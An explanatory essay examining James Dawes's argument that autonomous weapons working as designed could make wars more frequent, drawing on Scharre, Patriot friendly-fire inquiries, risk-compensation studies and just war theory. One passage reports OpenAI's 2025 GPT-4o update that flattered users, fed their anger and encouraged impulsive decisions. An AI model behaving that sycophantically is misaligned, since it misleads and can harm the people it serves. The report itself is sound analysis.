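# The "runaway gun" argument: how autonomous weapons that work correctly could make wars more frequent

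## What the argument claims and where it comes from

The "runaway gun" argument holds that autonomous weapons could do great harm even when they hit the targets their users intended, because governments that owned them would go to war more often. Once a person activates these weapons, they select and attack targets without anyone choosing each one. Most warnings about them concern failures, such as mistaking a child with a toy gun for a soldier.

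James Dawes, a human-rights scholar at Macalester College in the United States, made the argument in 2021 in The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. The first version appeared on September 29, and the defence news site C4ISRNET reprinted it as *An autonomous robot may have already killed people*. In December, after a United Nations conference in Geneva had failed to agree on a ban, Dawes updated the article in The Conversation as *UN fails to agree on killer robot ban as nations pour billions*. The update added material about the conference but kept the same reasoning.

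Autonomous weapons have seen little combat since. States met under the same UN convention in November 2026 and extended their talks to 2028 without committing to binding rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. Activists described a few cases of armed drones that can strike on their own reaching conflict zones, but no wide rollout. So nobody can yet count the wars that autonomous weapons have caused. Most of the evidence comes from remotely piloted drones, which are uncrewed aircraft whose targets a person chooses from a distance. How much of it applies to autonomous weapons depends on what the two kinds of weapon have in common.

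### Who chooses the target

Paul Scharre, a former American infantry soldier who works at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, gave a working definition of an autonomous weapon in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). Such a weapon searches for and attacks targets that meet criteria people wrote in advance, without a human operator choosing the specific target. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) makes the same distinction between targets selected through sensor processing and those selected through human input. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

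None of this requires artificial intelligence, and many military drones are not autonomous. Scharre compares two existing weapons that destroy radars. The HARM missile homes in on a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy loiters over a wide area and finds radars to attack by itself, so it counts as autonomous even though it is fairly simple.

Scharre sorts human control into three positions. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person to approve each attack. With a human on the loop, it carries on unless a person steps in to stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can step in while it operates, as with a household thermostat while the family is away. An autonomous weapon may have a human on the loop or out of it. If the machine is fast, a person on the loop may have very little control over it. Scharre's example is a passenger who could in principle grab the wheel of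 a self-driving car at highway speed in dense traffic, but who is not paying attention.

The claim about war depends on a person's distance from the fighting as well as their role in choosing targets. Someone flying a drone from another continent is about as safe as someone who launches an autonomous weapon and walks away, but the autonomous weapon requires fewer people because no one has to choose each target. Research on drones is therefore quite direct evidence of what happens when an attacker's soldiers face no danger. It is weaker evidence of what happens when an attacker hardly needs soldiers, or of how people react when a machine picks the target.

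### The broken gun

The image comes from Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018). A machine gun fires for as long as the gunner holds the trigger. When the gunner lets go, a small metal part called the sear catches the operating rod and stops the gun. If the sear is badly worn, it can fail to catch, and the gun keeps firing until it runs out of ammunition. This is called a runaway gun. The crew can stop it by breaking the ammunition belt while they try to keep the barrel pointed somewhere safe.

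Scharre was on patrol in Afghanistan when he heard of a real runaway gun. A gunner back at the outpost had tried to take apart a light machine gun without unloading it, and the sear, which holds back the bolt, came out with the pistol grip. The gun fired across the outpost into the far wall until someone broke the ammunition belt. Nobody died. In 2007, a runaway South African anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers on a firing range. It was not an autonomous weapon, and the fault was probably mechanical.

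*Army of None* compares a runaway gun to an autonomous weapon that fails when no one is in a position to stop it. Scharre thinks the weapon would be worse than the gun, because it would aim and because every other weapon of the same type would probably share the flaw. He is concerned with what he calls damage potential, the harm a failing system can do before a person can correct it. That analysis doesn't cover a weapon that behaves as its operator intended, since the 2016 report defines failure as a departure from the operator's intention. Later in the book, he discusses robots in standoffs between rival states and calls the complications "manageable if autonomous systems do what humans expect them to do".

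Dawes differs from him here. In The Conversation he uses the runaway gun to explain why an algorithm's mistakes differ from a soldier's. One targeting algorithm could be running in weapons across an entire continent, and would quickly make the same mistake in all of them. A gun crew can at least break the ammunition belt, but autonomous weapons, he writes, lack such a safeguard "by definition". This holds for weapons with a human out of the loop, but it is too strong as a claim about all autonomous weapons. The crew of a warship with the Aegis air-defence system, which Scharre classes as a supervised autonomous weapon, can cut the power and prevent a launch.

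Dawes then goes further than Scharre, writing that weaponized AI "need not even be defective to produce the runaway gun effect". He cites a hospital model, an image classifier and a hiring tool as examples of how algorithms that operate as designed can also spread errors through a population.

In those three examples, the software was "not defective" in the sense that it ran as built, but it produced results its owners would not have wanted. By Scharre's definition it still failed, because the people in charge intended something else. The claim about war needs a stricter sense, in which a weapon that works as designed hits the targets its makers and users meant it to hit, within the error rate they accepted. Dawes's examples do not cover that case. Neither does his later paper for the campaign group Article 36, *Autonomous weapons as a solution to war crimes?* (2022), which treats malfunction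 as a separate concern and blames the biased results on algorithms "operating as intended" in a biased environment.

### The claim about war

Dawes's essay lists four dangers and uses the runaway gun to illustrate one of them, misidentification. The gun represents one algorithm making many errors, which has no bearing on how often governments start wars. The claim about war comes several paragraphs later, after a discussion of cheap autonomous weapons spreading to terrorists as Kalashnikov rifles did. Dawes makes it when discussing "high-end proliferation", the danger that states will compete to build ever more devastating models, and does not mention the gun there.

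In the passage, he argues that high-end autonomous weapons will weaken two restraints that in the past kept some wars from starting and ended others sooner. People worried about the foreign civilians a war would kill, and they worried about the soldiers their own side would lose. An attacker with these weapons needs fewer soldiers and exposes fewer to danger, which changes how a government weighs starting or continuing a war. On civilians, he expects states to fit the weapons with "expensive ethical governors" and to quiet moral protest with what Agnes Callamard, a former UN special rapporteur, called the "myth of a surgical strike". He expects asymmetric wars, fought on the soil of countries that lack competing technology, to become especially common. He compares them to Soviet and American interventions during the Cold War, multiplied by every country that now wants such weapons. He doesn't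 count wars or estimate how large the increase would be.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed the ethical governor, software that would check each attack before the weapon carried it out and block any that would break the laws of war or harm too many civilians. Dawes opens his 2022 paper with Scharre's summary of Arkin's reasoning, which is that a robot would not get angry or frightened or want revenge, and could stop killing the instant that killing became unlawful. Dawes replies that atrocities come more from systems than from cruel or panicking individuals, and that machines are products of the same systems. Some militaries care little for the law and will program their weapons accordingly. He also expects initially tight limits to loosen through what the philosopher Jonathan Glover calls moral slide. In Glover's example, wartime blockades of cities made it easier to move from fairly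 targeted bombing to carpet bombing, and from there to Hiroshima.

Arkin and Dawes could both be right, because Arkin's claim is about conduct inside a war and Dawes's claim in The Conversation is about the number of wars. If governors halved the number of civilians killed in an average war, total civilian deaths would still rise once wars became more than twice as frequent. Dawes's argument applies even if the governor works. Concern for foreign civilians is less likely to keep a government from going to war when its leaders and voters expect few civilian deaths, and a governor would create that expectation if it worked or if people merely believed it did.

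In the 2022 paper, Dawes suggests a different route to the same result. He argues that violence is easier to inflict and to allow when the victim is far away, and that an autonomous weapon increases this distance because the target is only hypothetical at launch. On this account people care less about foreign civilians, whereas on the essay's account they may care as much as ever but believe that the weapons are clean. If the essay's account is correct, better information about civilian deaths should restore the restraint, but it might do little if people care less.

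### The argument in premises

If one takes "need not even be defective" from the passage on errors and adds it to the passage on war, the result is an argument that Dawes never sets out in one piece:

1. Concern for foreign civilians and concern for one's own soldiers have prevented some wars and shortened others.
2. Autonomous weapons, even when they work as designed, weaken both concerns as reasons not to start or prolong a war.
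3. Nothing equally strong takes the place of these two restraints.
4. So wars become more frequent, above all wars against states without the technology.

Premise 3 is not in the essay, and the conclusion does not follow without it. A government whose soldiers are all safe at home may still hesitate to go to war because of money, its allies' reactions, or the risk of retaliation. That risk probably explains why Dawes singles out states without the technology, since they are least able to retaliate in kind. Premise 1 also fails to distinguish preventing wars from shortening them. If a restraint mainly shortens wars, losing it makes wars longer but not necessarily more frequent.

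Researchers have since repeated the part of the argument about soldiers. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) write in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that machine learning already lets autonomous weapons replace soldiers in many battlefield roles, which reduces the human cost "and thus political cost" of offensive war. This inference assumes casualty sensitivity, meaning that public or official support for a war falls as deaths rise. Researchers can measure how far it falls.

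### What evidence could test it

Accident reports can show whether one algorithm repeats an error many times, with or without a defect, but they don't help assess any of the four steps about war.

Historical cases can help test whether deaths, or the fear of them, have stopped governments from fighting or made them quit. Drone campaigns provide the closest thing to direct evidence on whether autonomous weapons would make wars more frequent. But a government that sends drones might have sent pilots if it had no drones, and the record seldom shows whether it would have.

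Survey experiments are the cleanest way to test the claim that the weapons weaken the restraints. Researchers describe the same mission to different groups of people, change only whether soldiers are in danger, and compare how many support it. They can also vary the number of civilian deaths, or whether a person or a machine picks the target. But the answers come mostly from the public, and the claim is about a government's threshold for war, meaning how strong its reasons must be before it uses force. Legal documents are closer evidence of that threshold, since they record what officials thought they needed permission for when no troops were at risk. They also bear on premise 3, because law is one thing that might hold a government back once its soldiers are safe.

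Wargames and similar experiments offer another way to test premise 3. If players retaliate as hard after losing a machine as after losing a crew, fear of escalation may provide some of the restraint that fear for soldiers used to provide. Researchers use formal models of bargaining between states to work out whether more wars would follow if states lost less by fighting. More wars might not follow, because a state that faces a more willing attacker may concede more to avoid a fight. These models assume the smaller losses and provide no evidence that they occur. Dawes's essay doesn't address whether every war that the two restraints prevented ought to have been prevented. Answering that question requires moral theory, which can't show that wars will become more frequent.

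## Accident reports: when AI fails and when it works as built

Accident investigators study systems that did something their owners did not want. Their findings are mainly relevant to Dawes's warning about repeated errors, because a government that goes to war more readily with reliable weapons has not had an accident. Telling a failure from a system working as built is harder than it looks, since some systems that people say failed were following their instructions exactly.

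### How much damage one fault can do

Scharre's 2016 report deals only with safety. He assumes that an autonomous weapon can do its job lawfully under most conditions, and asks how much worse its failures would be than those of a similar weapon with a human in the loop. His answer depends on the weapon's damage potential, which is partly determined by its inherent hazard, or how much harm a wrong attack would do. A weapon with 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one with a taser, and a weapon that targets people is more hazardous to civilians than one that targets radars. Damage potential also depends on how long a failure goes uncorrected, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel.

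Scharre gives no formula, but invented numbers show how these factors combine. Suppose a faulty weapon attacks a wrong target every 10 seconds and carries enough ammunition for 60 attacks. If an operator stops it after a minute, it makes 6 wrong attacks. If nobody can stop it, it makes 60 over ten minutes. One hundred identical weapons with the same fault would make 600 wrong attacks if each were stopped after a minute, and 6,000 if none could be stopped. If each weapon carried ammunition for only five attacks, stopping it after a minute would make no difference, because it would have run out after 50 seconds.

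These figures are upper limits, since a weapon must find something to attack. Scharre shows why reach and endurance matter by imagining the same faulty radar seeker in different weapons. A HARM missile flies for only about four and a half minutes, so it has little chance to find a wrong target. A Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, but it can hit only one target. A hypothetical autonomous drone with several missiles could roam for 8 to 24 hours and keep attacking until it ran out of missiles. If the same drone had to ask a person before each strike, the operator could halt the attacks once the first missile went astray. Scharre concludes that autonomous weapons inherently have a higher damage potential than weapons under human control, even if they fail less often.

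Dawes's comparison between human and algorithmic error depends on the last step in the arithmetic, from one weapon to 100. Scharre adds that thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake in the same way. Identical weapons could, but only if something triggers their shared flaw in all of them. When eight American F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line. Testers had missed the problem, and the crossing triggered it in every aircraft on the same flight. If a flaw were triggered only by a rare combination of weather and radar interference, every weapon would still have it, but fewer would fail at once.

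Testing cannot remove all such flaws. According to figures Scharre cites, rigorous testing has in some cases cut software errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per thousand lines of code. Even at the lower rate, the more than 20 million lines in an F-35 fighter would contain at least 2,000 errors, though most would presumably be harmless. He also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that "normal accidents" are inevitable, given enough time, in systems that are complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a fault in one part spreads to others before anyone can react. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, applies the same theory to autonomous weapons and concludes that human-machine teams would not be enough to prevent unintended harm.

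A failure could also start a war. Launching a Harpy is a decision to use force, because it cannot come back. A drone can return, so a commander could send it to patrol a disputed area before any fighting has begun. Scharre points out that using a fully autonomous drone for this might leave the decision to start hostilities to the drone. It could correctly identify an enemy radar and destroy it when the side that sent it wanted no attack. Wars that began this way would also make wars more frequent, but Dawes's claim is about governments that choose war because it has become easier.

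### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks incoming objects by radar, classifies them by computer and fires missiles at them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft and killed three airmen. The accidents are good evidence that people who are supposed to catch a computer's error can miss it.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first. Late on March 22, a Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery began to track it. The symbol on the battery's radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. Its crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they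 did, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

The computer mistook the jet for a missile because its programmed criteria were very broad. They covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado's flight profile met them as the jet began its descent. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat from Iraq. It also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet, because its flight path was changing. But the Army trains Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

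The jet's identification friend or foe (IFF) system should have identified it by answering a coded radio signal. The system had a fault that the aircrew did not know about, probably a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery could send the encrypted version of the signal, but nobody had loaded the codes for the unencrypted version that all coalition aircraft used. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from the rest of the force, not that a machine chose its own targets.

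According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story, Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed IFF transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed their procedures. The British board agreed that a working transponder would have prevented the attack, but it also listed the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the training and the planning of air routes as contributory factors. Its list is more useful here because it covers more than the malfunction. The classification software ran as programmed, but its programmers had described the enemy too loosely.

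The second accident, on April 2, killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, and the published accounts disagree about how it happened. In Scharre's version, electromagnetic interference probably created a false missile track. An operator then brought the battery to "ready" without realising or remembering that it was in an automatic firing mode. The battery fired, and its missile hit the F/A-18 for reasons Army investigators could not establish. According to Central Command's official summary, described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch.

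The difference matters because in Scharre's version the machine fired without anyone intending it to, while in Central Command's version people gave the order on bad information. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed the Patriot's performance and warned that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of these incidents. If Central Command was right, the accident also shows a weakness of identical systems. When two batteries share a flaw, the second report adds little to the first, even though they seem to confirm each other.

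The board's figures show how an error can be very rare and still unacceptable. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and about 60 Patriot units were in the field. The board estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so two shootdowns represent an error rate of roughly one in a million or lower. But the Patriots fired on only 11 targets in the campaign, nine Iraqi missiles and two coalition aircraft, so 18 percent of the engagements were friendly fire. Scharre warns that officials may think a 1-in-10,000 chance of hitting their own side is safe, when a million encounters at that rate would produce 100 such accidents.

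The Defense Science Board also thought the system suited a different war. Its makers had built it for heavy missile attacks, which leave little time to think, so it worked largely automatically and its operators learned to trust the software. In Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, and that ratio made the same software dangerous. The board recommended more operator involvement and control.

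Scharre accepts that human involvement did not prevent either accident, but he thinks it stopped them from multiplying. After the Tornado was lost, commanders kept the Patriots on standby. He expects a fully autonomous Patriot would have gone on shooting down aircraft, since the conditions behind the first accident were likely to recur. This is a guess, though it has some support. A day after the Tornado was lost, an American F-16 pilot destroyed the radar of a Patriot battery that had locked onto him, and Patriots had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training.

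The runaway gun at Lohatlha, South Africa, in 2007 is a purer case of damage potential. During an exercise, the twin-barrelled 35-millimetre gun swung round and fired into the crews of neighbouring guns before anyone could stop it. The accident shows that people standing beside a weapon may be unable to correct it if it fires fast enough, though it isn't evidence about targeting algorithms.

None of this supports the claim that autonomous weapons could make wars more frequent, and some of it counts against that claim. An autonomous weapon that might turn on its owner's troops puts those troops back in danger, which restores one of the two restraints on war that Dawes expects such weapons to weaken. A government that knew its weapons were unreliable would have a reason to stay out of a war that it might enter with reliable ones. But a government that wrongly believed its weapons were reliable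 could start a war as readily as if they were, and discover the flaw afterwards.

### Dawes's civilian examples

*Humanity's Final Arms Race*, Common Dreams' reprint of Dawes's December essay, mentions a hospital model, an image classifier and a hiring tool in a single sentence. Their differences matter to the argument, and only the classifier, Google's photo labeller, clearly spread its errors among the public.

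Rich Caruana and colleagues described the pneumonia model in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of program on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. One program produced rules that people could read, including a rule that asthma lowered the risk of death. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. Doctors who followed the rule and sent these patients home would have withheld the care that accounted for their lower risk.

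A neural network was the most accurate of the programs, but the researchers assumed that it had learned the same pattern and decided not to use it on patients. They preferred a less accurate model whose workings they could inspect, because the network might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed. The example supports Dawes on one point, since the software worked exactly as built and would still have been dangerous. But no errors spread, because the people in charge caught the problem before the network was used.

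Google did release its photo labeller to the public, and in 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend as gorillas. Google apologised and stopped the program from using the label. When Wired tested the service more than two years later, it still did not label gorillas at all. Google had removed the word instead of fixing the classifier, which fits Dawes's point that makers often don't know how to correct such errors. His description of an algorithm that produces "internally correct outcomes" doesn't fit this case, because the labeller was meant to identify what was in a photo and got it wrong.

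In 2018, Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported on the hiring tool, which Amazon's engineers had begun building in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. They trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and it learned to mark down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". It also downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the program to treat those terms neutrally but could not rule out that it would discriminate in other ways, and disbanded the team by early 2017. Dastin's sources said recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations but had not relied on them alone, while Amazon said its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates. Dawes writes that the tool systematically gave negative scores to women, which is broader than what Reuters found.

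A more recent case better supports what Dawes wanted to show. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and the new version flattered users. It endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. The results of the company's standard tests and of trials with a small group of users looked good. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway.

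The model was doing what its training had rewarded, in a very large number of conversations at once. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days, which was the time to correction in Scharre's terms. Because every copy ran on servers OpenAI controlled, one decision corrected all of them. Autonomous weapons out of radio contact would behave just as uniformly but could not be corrected this way. A single flattering answer also does far less harm than a single missile, so the comparison is useful for understanding how errors spread, but not how bad they are.

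### Three kinds of harm

These cases can be compared by what the owners would do after learning what their system had done. If it had malfunctioned, they would repair it to work as designed. The Tornado's transponder and the gun at Lohatlha are clear examples, and Google's labeller is close to them. If a system has correctly carried out a flawed objective or learned from misleading data, nothing is broken, so the owners would have to change the instructions or the data. This applies to the pneumonia model, Amazon's tool, the flattering chatbot and the Patriot's broad criteria. But if a system has met its owners' actual goals, they have no reason to change it. They may use it more, and that use causes the harm.

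Dawes's examples are malfunctions or flawed instructions, but his claim about war concerns harm from using weapons that work as built. A government that wins a war with accurate weapons and few losses will not ask the manufacturer to fix them. Any restraint on the government has to come from outside the weapon, or from the government's own view of when war is justified.

Official definitions blur some of these distinctions. UNIDIR adopts the Pentagon's definition of a failure, which includes a system's inability to perform "as intended or designed". The "or" means that the definition covers flawed instructions as well as malfunctions. The Patriot's classifier counts as a failure because it performed as its programmers designed it but not as its owners intended. UNIDIR also quotes AI researchers whose definition of machine-learning accidents explicitly includes harm that results when developers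 specify the wrong objective.

Harm from use falls outside both definitions. UNIDIR counts an event as an accident only if a weapon harms people nobody meant to harm, or harms people at a time or place nobody intended. A soldier killed in an unnecessary war by a missile that someone meant to hit him is not an accident victim by this definition. Collections of accident reports will therefore never include the deaths Dawes predicts from more frequent wars, however many there are, so the absence of those deaths from the reports is not evidence against the claim.

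Better engineering reduces malfunctions, and better testing and clearer objectives reduce the harm from flawed instructions. None of these reduces the harm from using weapons that work as built, and they could increase it if they make a government more confident that a war will go well.

### When accuracy improves and harm still grows

The number of mistakes depends on how often people use a weapon as well as how accurate it is. Suppose a weapon hits the wrong target in 2 percent of its attacks. A government that carries out 1,000 attacks with it makes 20 mistakes. Engineers then halve the error rate to 1 percent, and the government, reassured, carries out 10,000 attacks. It now makes 100 mistakes, five times as many as before. The number would have fallen only if the government had carried out fewer than 2,000 attacks.

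The mistakes are also a small part of the total, since the older weapon hit 980 intended targets and the newer one hit 9,900. Many people would count those hits as successes if the wars were justified. But if the government would otherwise have avoided the wars, the accurate attacks probably did most of the harm, and the error rates would be the same.

The example assumes that people respond to a safer tool by using it more. Economists who study this in traffic call it risk compensation. Sam Peltzman made the best-known case for it in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), which examined the safety equipment that American law had required in new cars since the 1960s. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20 percent higher without the equipment. Peltzman projected deaths from the trend before the rules and found that the rules had not reduced the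 total. Some of his data suggested that fewer people died inside cars, but that more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents. He took this to mean that drivers who felt safer drove more dangerously.

The war claim has a similar structure. The equipment worked, the people it protected took more risks, and outsiders suffered some of the harm. Peltzman's pedestrians correspond to the foreign civilians in Dawes's argument.

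But Peltzman's finding has not held up well. Leon Robertson, an early critic, objected that Peltzman's figures mixed cars covered by the rules with vehicles that were not. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested the idea more directly in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003) by comparing American states that introduced seat-belt laws at different times. They found that wearing belts saved the lives of people in cars, though fewer than officials had claimed, and that deaths among people outside cars did not rise significantly. Drivers may be a little less careful when they are safer, but the evidence does not show that this usually cancels out the benefit.

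Governments might respond to greater safety more strongly than drivers do. A driver who speeds up because of a seat belt still risks a crash, injury and a fine, and gains only a few minutes. A government whose soldiers are all out of danger may have lost one of its strongest reasons not to fight, and it may gain a great deal by winning. But governments go to war far less often than people drive, and a safer weapon leaves their other reasons for caution in place. The traffic studies can show that the effect is possible, and that nobody should assume it is large without measuring it.

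The two cases also differ in who benefits. Seat belts save enough lives that a small amount of risk compensation still leaves fewer people dead, even counting any extra pedestrian deaths. Protecting an attacker's soldiers doesn't protect civilians in the country it attacks. If autonomous weapons killed as many civilians per war as the weapons they replaced, even a slight increase in the number of wars would kill more civilians. The attacker's own losses might fall at the same time, and its government and voters would see that improvement first.

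Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe called this broader kind of danger structural risk in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). It arises when a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. They observed that people usually sort the risks of AI into accidents and misuse, and that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, where a better design or a more responsible user would have prevented it. One of their concerns was that AI might make it easier to find and destroy another state's nuclear forces. A state that feared losing its weapons might become quicker to launch them in a crisis, even if the AI systems worked perfectly and nobody used them to attack.

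Dawes's claim about war is mostly a structural one in this sense, because the weapon changes what the government that owns it stands to lose in a war. Some of the resulting wars could also be misuse, if a government knowingly took advantage of its safety to attack a weaker neighbour without good cause. Others could come from officials who each acted reasonably, given what they expected to lose and achieve by going to war.

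Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered a way to look for dangers that accident reports miss, but they did not measure how strongly decision-makers respond to any particular technology, so calling the risk structural does not make it more likely. Their approach also applies to effects that could make war less likely. If a weapon makes one state more willing to fight, its rivals may build weapons of their own, which would put the first state's soldiers back in danger.

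## Moral theory: should danger to soldiers and civilians hold back war?

Even if Dawes is right that governments go to war more readily when their soldiers are safe and they expect few civilian deaths, it doesn't follow that anyone should want soldiers to stay in danger. Armies owe their soldiers protection, and fear of casualties keeps governments out of some wars they ought to fight. Philosophers worried that war could become too easy to start long before anyone could build an autonomous weapon, and their different reasons for worrying support different remedies.

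### Kant's cautious citizens

The classic version of the argument is in Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795). In what Kant calls a republic, a government needs its citizens' consent to declare war. The citizens know that they will have to fight, pay for the war, repair the damage and carry the debt, so Kant expects them to be very cautious. A ruler who treats the state as his property gives up nothing, not even his banquets or hunting, so he can go to war for trivial reasons and leave his diplomats to justify it.

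Autonomous weapons would spare citizens the fighting, but they would still have to pay for the machines and for repairing any damage from an enemy who can hit back. Kant wanted to forbid states from borrowing for their conflicts with other states, because easy credit helps rulers start the wars they are already inclined to start. By Kant's reasoning, voters spared the fighting would still have a reason to object if their government raised taxes for every war, but buying autonomous weapons with borrowed money would postpone the bill.

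Kant's citizens hold back from war for their own sake, and the hardships he lists don't include harm to foreign civilians, so his argument supports only one of Dawes's two restraints. Kant also assumes that the people who consent to a war will fight in it. In a country with a professional army, most voters can approve a war without expecting to serve, and the danger to soldiers restrains them only if they care about the soldiers. Even before machines replace any soldiers, this restraint is weaker than the one Kant described.

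### Kahn and Asaro on fighting without risk

The legal scholar Paul Kahn examined soldiers' right to kill in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002). Traditionally, soldiers on opposing sides may kill each other because each threatens the other, but American military policy was moving towards wars in which only one side faced danger. In Robert Mark Simpson's (2015) summary of the argument, the usual justification no longer holds when the weaker side poses no threat to the stronger. The stronger side's soldiers must then treat their opponents more as police treat suspects. For Kahn, that requires different rules of engagement and different institutions to control the decision to use force.

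The argument doesn't predict more wars, and it overlooks killing in defense of others. A police sniper may shoot a gunman who is holding a hostage, even though the gunman is no threat to the sniper. A drone crew might likewise justify killing a fighter who is about to attack a village. But the sniper answers to a police chief and a court, so the example supports Kahn's point that institutions should limit the use of force if fear for soldiers no longer does.

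The philosopher Peter Asaro applied the worry about easy wars to robots in his 2008 paper *How Just Could a Robot War Be?* In passages that Blanchard and Taddeo (2022) quote in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, he describes democratic leaders who have to campaign for a war that many citizens oppose. An estimate of how many of the country's own people will die is central to the campaign, so leaders have learned to prefer relatively safe ways of fighting and to invest in technology that makes fighting safer. Asaro thought one of the strongest moral objections to robot soldiers was the fear that they would help leaders take an unwilling nation into war. According to a magazine article reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Peter Mario Asaro*, he found robot soldiers neither completely acceptable nor completely unacceptable under just war theory.

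Just war theory judges the decision to go to war separately from conduct during it. To go to war justly, a government needs a just cause and legitimate authority, the harm the war does must be proportionate to its goals, and war must be a last resort. Blanchard and Taddeo, whose research the UK Ministry of Defence funded, argue that Asaro's worry is not really an objection to the weapons under these principles. In their view, a government that starts a war without properly trying the alternatives acts unjustly whatever weapons it has, and its leaders are at fault. They also doubt that anyone can calculate how a weapon will affect proportionality across a series of unforeseeable wars, especially if the weapon changes what people mean by war.

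Blanchard and Taddeo are right that a tempting weapon doesn't change what leaders ought to do. But Asaro and Dawes are predicting what leaders will do, and people share some responsibility for wrongs they knowingly make easier. A shopkeeper who sells a knife to a man shouting threats can't excuse himself by saying the stabbing was the customer's choice. Blanchard and Taddeo accept that the wars Asaro feared may happen, and deny only that these principles are the right tool for judging the weapons.

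Replacing soldiers with machines can also change which wars are just, because proportionality depends on the harm to all sides. In an invented example, an intervention would save 3,000 people but kill 2,000 of the intervening soldiers and 1,500 other people, more than it saved. If machines replaced the soldiers, it would kill 1,500 people and might become proportionate. Some of the additional wars would therefore be wars that had been wrong only because of the danger to soldiers, while others would be as unjust as before but easier to start.

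### Moyn on humane war

In *Humane* (2021), the legal historian Samuel Moyn makes a related argument about concern for foreign civilians. He argues that after 2001 American lawyers and activists focused so much on how their country fought, including its use of torture, that opposition to the fighting itself faded. The wars became cleaner, which made them easier to continue. Moyn thinks people who make war more humane can end up helping to prolong it, a worry he traces back to Tolstoy, though he doesn't recommend crueller wars. The political theorist Ian Clark, whom Blanchard and Taddeo quote, describes a long-held view that humane warfare undermines the goal of making war rarer and finally eliminating it.

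Moyn's thesis mostly concerns wars that go on too long, so it bears more on Dawes's claim that the two restraints shorten wars than on his claim that they prevent them. It is also an interpretation of one country's history. Americans may have put up with long wars because few of their soldiers were dying, or because they had no draft, and it is hard to separate these causes from the effect of cleaner methods.

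If Moyn is right, better weapons make the problem worse. In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, Nathan Wood grants everything that supporters claim for autonomous weapons, including that they aim better than people and can take risks to be sure of a target. He concludes that machines this capable would rarely need to kill, so making them lethal would be wrong. A war fought with non-lethal machines is an extreme case of Moyn's problem. It might kill hardly anyone, and by his reasoning a government could continue it almost indefinitely. Counting deaths would not explain what was wrong with such a war, because an occupation stops people from governing themselves even if nobody dies.

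### The duty to protect soldiers

Bradley Strawser defended remotely piloted drones in 2010 with what he called the principle of unnecessary risk. As the philosopher Erich Riesen explains in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the Blog of the APA, the principle holds that a state should not expose its soldiers to lethal risks that it can avoid while still completing the mission. On this view, the military is obliged to use a drone in a just military action if it can replace a piloted aircraft without a significant loss of capability, and it doesn't owe the enemy a fair fight.

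Strawser's principle applies only to just actions. A government fighting a war it should never have started can protect its soldiers by bringing them home. But an army that buys safer weapons for a just war will still have them when its leaders consider an unjust one. The principle and the threshold argument could both be correct, because the principle concerns how a government should fight and the threshold argument concerns which wars it will later be tempted to start.

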